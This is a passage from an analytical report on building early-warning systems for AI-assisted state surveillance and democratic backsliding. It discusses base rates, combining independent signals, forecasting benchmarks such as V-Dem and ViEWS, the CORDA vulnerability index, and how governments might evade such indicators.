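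The other safeguard is to treat governments equally, and Anthropic's report offers some evidence that the company does so. It linked one influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, even though the country is a US partner. That operation had profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. But Anthropic has not explained why established democracies' own agencies do not appear in its surveillance cases.

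A provider could test its reviewers for bias by giving them pairs of invented cases that differ only in the country. In one, a Chinese police bureau has a model summarise hostile posts about its officers every day, and in the other an American immigration agency does the same. Differences in courts and oversight could justify different judgements, so the cases can specify that these are identical. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of the Chinese cases and 40 percent of the American ones, the provider's table of countries is not neutral. The published table should also state how many accounts investigators examined in each country, because finding no operations among 5,000 accounts is much stronger evidence than finding none among five.

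## Combining indicators into a warning

A rise in confirmed surveillance operations, or in police tenders that have vanished, is a warning only if someone has stated in advance how large a rise matters, what it predicts will happen, and by when.

### From a measurement to an alarm

Researchers who track how many police tenders vanish from the web, for example, could turn that record into an alarm in four steps:

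1. Baseline. For two years, between 3 and 7 percent of police notices disappeared within a month, about the same as for schools.
2. Threshold. The alarm goes off if more than 12 percent of police notices disappear in two consecutive months while the figure for schools stays below 7 percent.
3. Time window. The alarm covers the next 24 months.
4. Named event. It predicts that rights groups will document at least ten people whom the police found with AI and detained for peaceful political activity.

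A warning needs a named event and a deadline, because otherwise almost any later bad news could count as a success. Researchers also have to set the threshold before they see the data, because otherwise a chance result could count as a warning. A researcher who watches 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident, has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

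The baseline should account for the timing of elections. Machine Learning for Peace, a project that tracks repression through news reports, found that governments moving away from democracy increase censorship in the six months before an election. Analysts should therefore compare a rise in those months with the same period before the previous election, because comparing it with an ordinary month would make it look more alarming than it is.

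V-Dem's *2022-2023 Forecasts* meet most of these requirements. They estimate the probability that each of 169 countries will have at least one "closing event" within two years in each of six areas, including information. A closing event occurs when an area's V-Dem score falls from one year to the next by at least the amount V-Dem set for that area, which leaves little room to argue about whether one happened. But V-Dem's experts supply the data for both the events and many of the predictors, so a change in the experts' mood could make a forecast come true.

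Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an alternative based on separate, specific events. The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users 153 questions relevant to American democracy. One is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, which users considered 3.5 percent likely. Forecasters could answer similar questions about AI, such as whether a court in a given country will cite a chatbot conversation in a political conviction before 2029.

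### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The base rate, meaning how often the event occurs in an ordinary year, largely determines how far anyone can trust an alarm. Suppose a signal covers 179 countries and the event begins in 4 percent of them each year, or about seven. The signal catches 80 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other countries. All three rates are invented. The signal then produces about 6 true alarms and 17 false ones, so only one alarm in four is right. In general:

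Share of alarms that are right = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

- b is the base rate, here 0.04.
- s is the share of real cases that the signal catches, here 0.8.
- f is the share of other countries that it wrongly flags, here 0.1.

The same signal's alarms are more likely to be right in periods when the event it warns of is more common. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports that the yearly rate of one related event, a country's fall to a more autocratic type of regime, has ranged from about 1.4 to 10 percent. One in ten of the invented signal's alarms would be right at the lowest rate, and nearly half at the highest.

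Requiring two signals before issuing a warning removes most of the false alarms. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of the unaffected countries will trigger both signals (10 percent of 10 percent), and 73 percent of the joint alarms will be correct. However, only 64 percent of the real cases will trigger both.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real cases caught | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
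|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 5.7 | 17.2 | 25% |
| Both of two independent signals | 64% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 73% |
| Both of two signals with a common source | 72% | 5.2 | 8.6 | 38% |
| Any two of three independent signals | 90% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 57% |

Researchers can also use a cheap signal to choose where to run an expensive test. Submitting 1,000 reworded posts to platforms in 179 countries every year, or running a large list experiment in each, would cost too much, but the first signal flags only 23 countries. Running the second test only in those countries costs about an eighth as much as running it everywhere, and agreement between the two tests is still as reliable as in the second row of the table.

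How accurate a warning must be depends on how people will act on it. A warning that is right a quarter of the time is reason enough to start archiving a country's tenders and court files, but a poor reason to impose sanctions.

### Signals that share a source

The third row of the table covers two signals that draw partly on the same information. For example, a mistaken news story about police software could lead both V-Dem's experts to lower a country's monitoring score and Freedom House's analysts to mark it down. If half of the first signal's false alarms recur in the second, the joint alarm wrongly flags 5 percent of unaffected countries instead of 1 percent. Even if 90 percent of the first signal's true alarms also occur in the second, only 38 percent of joint alarms are correct. If the second signal copies the first, the figure drops back to 25 percent.

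Scores from language models are hard to use as a second opinion because each model tends to err in its own direction. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, found that the models' democracy ratings mostly matched experts' ratings. Where they differed, one model consistently rated countries too low and another nearly always rated them too high. Asking the first model about ten aspects of a country would produce ten signals with the same bias.

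Indicators from different sources can share a cause. After a wave of protest, a government may buy cameras, cut off mobile internet and arrest organisers, so purchase records, network tests and arrest counts all change sharply at the same time. These changes would be consistent with unrest, but they would be little evidence that AI was helping the police. It is better to combine signals with different weaknesses, such as a tender for software that reads posts and a sudden rise in arrests away from the protest itself. Lists from two AI providers can also corroborate each other, provided neither company alerted the other.

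### How well existing forecasts perform

With good data, it is possible to forecast adverse regime transitions, as V-Dem does. An adverse transition is a drop from one year to the next on a scale that runs from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn 2019) introduced the project as the first public system of its kind. The system averages three machine-learning models, which use more than 400 variables to estimate each country's risk of such a drop over the next two years. About 4 percent of the cases in the data end in one.

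V-Dem reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 for test forecasts from 2010 to 2019. This means that 85 percent of the time, a randomly chosen country heading for a drop received a higher risk than a randomly chosen other country. Guessing would give 0.50. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are right as forecasters lower the threshold to catch more cases, was 0.45. A forecast that assigns every country the base rate would score 0.04.

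The second score is more useful for a rare event. The invented signal, which catches 80 percent of cases and gives false alarms in 10 percent of the rest, would also have an area of 0.85 under the ROC curve, yet three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a forecaster who never gave a warning would be right 96 percent of the time.

The scale also has a ceiling effect. A closed autocracy already has the worst classification, so it cannot undergo an adverse transition, however much surveillance its government adds.

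Forecasts of political violence have a longer record of public testing. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which has published monthly forecasts since July 2018. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 months of these forecasts with later events in Africa and found that they performed about as well as earlier tests had suggested. But a separate check of the original system showed that it had overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful, missing cases such as Eritrea.

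Early warnings are meant to predict new outbreaks of violence, which are the hardest part of the task. Most of the violence in the ViEWS data belongs to conflicts already under way, so a model can score well by predicting that they will continue. Hegre and colleagues' model for outbreaks performed poorly by the usual measures, although it was the best at identifying the first month of a conflict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) attributes the problem to training models to minimize total error. Correctly predicting a rare outbreak reduces that error only a little, while a false alarm can add a lot, so the models learn to predict calm. The paper suggests rewarding models separately for correctly predicting outbreaks in places without recent violence.

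Simple forecasting models are hard to beat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier contest to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths, most models did worse than one that always predicted no change. In the next contest, run by the Oslo institute PRIO, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. By February 2025 the organisers' own benchmark was leading at both the national and the local level.

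Entrants in the new contest were asked to give probabilities for a range of outcomes, because a single number can hide the danger. This is also true of forecasts of repression. A 1 percent chance of 3,000 political arrests has the same average as a certainty of 30, but only the first calls for an alarm.

Expert forecasts have a different fault, which is that they can exaggerate the danger. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 bad events in American politics that political scientists had assessed in advance. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. They were still good at ranking the dangers. Only one of the 40 events that the median expert rated below 50 percent occurred, compared with 13 of the 16 rated above 75 percent.

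Little's measure of error was the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Individual forecasts scored 0.20. The median of all the experts scored 0.17, and correcting it for pessimism reduced the error to 0.10. Giving every event a 22 percent chance would have matched the median's 0.17, although nobody knew that rate beforehand. Because Little appears to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, it would probably help less with new ones.

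### Whether digital indicators improve forecasts

*Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) forecasts electoral violence using the Digital Society Project's ratings, other V-Dem data and World Bank statistics. The combined forecasts don't show how much the digital ratings contribute. This could be tested with the method ViEWS uses, removing one model from the combination to see whether the forecasts get worse. There seems to be no published result of this kind for digital indicators and regime change.

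More frequent data ought to help with timing. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, added monthly figures on civic freedoms because yearly data cannot follow a crisis that develops in weeks. The ViEWS models based on recent protests are a reason for caution, because they also used monthly data but performed poorly. Hegre and colleagues concluded that these models needed more careful design.

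Internet shutdowns have received more forecasting work than any other form of digital repression. The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Provides Clues for Verifying Internet Shutdown Risk* describes a calculator that estimates shutdown risk from protests, elections and past shutdowns. The calculator put Myanmar's risk at 100 percent and India's, the next highest, at about 16 percent. Myanmar's rating is probably correct, but anyone who follows the country could have given the same rating without the calculator.

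A model that includes OONI's network tests is better at predicting where shutdowns will happen than when. AegisVPN's *shutdown risk* gives the model an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for telling countries apart and a median of 0.74 for telling dangerous days from ordinary ones within a country. The model was useful for predicting timing in 13 of 23 countries. These are the developer's own figures, and a VPN service has an interest in publicising shutdowns. Still, the gap between the two scores is plausible, because a government may decide on a shutdown quickly even though its general willingness to cut off the internet changes slowly.

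### The CORDA index and the choice of average

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, is meant to measure how vulnerable countries are to AI-amplified democratic decline. It scores 27 countries on 29 AI-specific indicators and 88 others, grouped into five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, weak state capacity and polarisation. Higher scores mean lower vulnerability. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies.

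An ordinary democracy index would produce a similar list, so it is hard to tell what the AI indicators add. The designers included the 88 non-AI indicators partly so that an autocracy would lose more points than a democracy with the same AI capability. That is a reasonable view of the danger, but it makes the score less specific to AI. Publishing a second ranking based only on the 29 AI indicators would show how much they matter.

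The overall score is the arithmetic mean of the drivers, and the ranking depends on that choice. For two numbers:

Arithmetic mean = (a + b) / 2

Geometric mean = √(a × b)

A country that scores 50 on both of two drivers has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 50. One that scores 90 and 10 still has an arithmetic mean of 50, but its geometric mean is √900, or 30. A high score can make up for a low one in the arithmetic mean, while uneven scores reduce the geometric mean. New Zealand, which scores relatively poorly on polarisation, ranks 10th with the arithmetic mean and 19th with the geometric mean. Other choices, such as the weights, hardly changed CORDA's ranking.

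The better rule depends on whether strengths in some indicators compensate for weaknesses in others. An independent court can limit what the police do with a surveillance system, so the arithmetic mean makes some sense there, but low economic inequality doesn't give a dissident that kind of protection. Neither rule is good at detecting sudden change, because averaging over many indicators dilutes it. If all 117 indicators had equal weight, a 50-point fall in one would lower the arithmetic mean by only 0.4 points.

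CORDA is best used to decide where to look, since it does not specify an event or a deadline. Its designers argue that vulnerability is worth measuring early because a transition to AI-supported autocracy may be harder to reverse than earlier transitions. They leave AI-strengthened surveillance for later work, so the index does not yet account for how one police officer with a language model could do the work of many.

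### Evasion once the indicators are known

A government that knows which signs outsiders watch can try to hide them, for example by buying software through a cloud contract, charging a critic with tax evasion or running an open-weight model on its own computers. Suppose this cuts the share of real cases that the hypothetical signal catches from 80 to 40 percent, while false alarms in other countries stay the same. The signal would then give about 3 true alarms and 17 false ones. It would also be least reliable for the governments most worried about being caught.

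A rule that requires two signals to agree is especially easy to defeat, because hiding either one is enough. Requiring any two of three is safer. If a government hides one signal completely, the other two can still trigger a warning together and will catch 64 percent of cases. A system should also include at least one sign that is hard to hide. Critics' behaviour is one example, because it changes when officials frighten them into silence, whereas officials can delete a tender in an afternoon. Such signs appear later, however, so they make a warning harder to evade but reduce lead time.

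Governments can also exploit the rules for missing data. CORDA counts only the indicators for which a country has data. If a country scores 80, 80 and 20 on three equally weighted indicators, it averages 60, but if its government stops publishing the third, the average rises to 80. CORDA's 30 percent limit on missing data restricts this tactic but doesn't prevent it. A warning system should treat the disappearance of a regularly published figure as a warning sign itself.

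Keeping everything secret would make evasion harder, but nobody could check whether researchers had set their thresholds in advance. Researchers could instead publish the event, the window and the general type of indicator, and deposit the exact thresholds, search terms and test posts with a university until the window closes. Governments would then know that researchers were monitoring their tenders, but not which search terms were being used.

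### Pressure on those who publish

Warnings also depend on people who can lose their funding. Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space* gives November 2024 as the last month of the project's data and forecasts. The project lost its funding in February 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled the Defense Department's Minerva research programme and dismantled the US foreign aid agency. Those cuts went far beyond one project, so they are not evidence that anybody objected to its findings. But anyone relying on its forecasts of repression lost them. The aid freeze also left Freedom House without money to assess many countries.

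Governments can more easily put direct pressure on publishers when most alarms are false. A flagged government can correctly point out that three of every four such alarms are wrong. Publishers can prepare by giving probabilities, publicly listing their misses and false alarms, and stating from the start what share of alarms they expect to be right. A fixed rule for issuing alarms also helps when the flagged government is a donor or a donor's ally, because staff then have to explain any decision to withhold one. Keeping independent copies of the data in several countries would at least let another group continue the series if the publisher stopped.

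### Testing a system on past cases

Researchers should test an alarm on years with known outcomes before anyone relies on it. V-Dem's procedure is a good model. It trains on data from 1970 to 2009, uses 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012, then adds a year and repeats. One weakness is that the test uses a single late version of the data, which includes later corrections. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes the same problem in its monthly data, where editors sometimes add a report months after an event and file it under the month the event happened.

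Researchers also have to choose their cases without looking at the signals. If they study only Moscow, Xinjiang and other places where surveillance led to arrests, every camera purchase will look like a good predictor. The test must include cities that bought the same cameras and used them to collect fares. It should also compare the indicators with a simple baseline, such as a forecast that the worst governments last year will be the worst again this year.

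False alarms should be examined individually, because a wrong forecast can still have identified a real danger. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) makes this argument about north-eastern Nigeria, where a forecasting model predicted violence that did not occur after the armed group Boko Haram temporarily retreated in 2015. An alarm about AI surveillance might likewise count as false because a court blocked the system, or because the police used it and nobody found out.

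Researchers can use past cases to estimate a signal's false alarm rate much sooner than the share of real cases it catches. If a signal wrongly flags 17 of 172 unaffected countries in its first year, its true false alarm rate is probably between 6 and 15 percent. But at seven real cases a year, it takes about three years to collect 20, and if the signal catches 16 of those, the true share could still be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. Police forces could hardly have used language models before late 2022, so researchers may not yet have 20 well-documented cases involving them to test.
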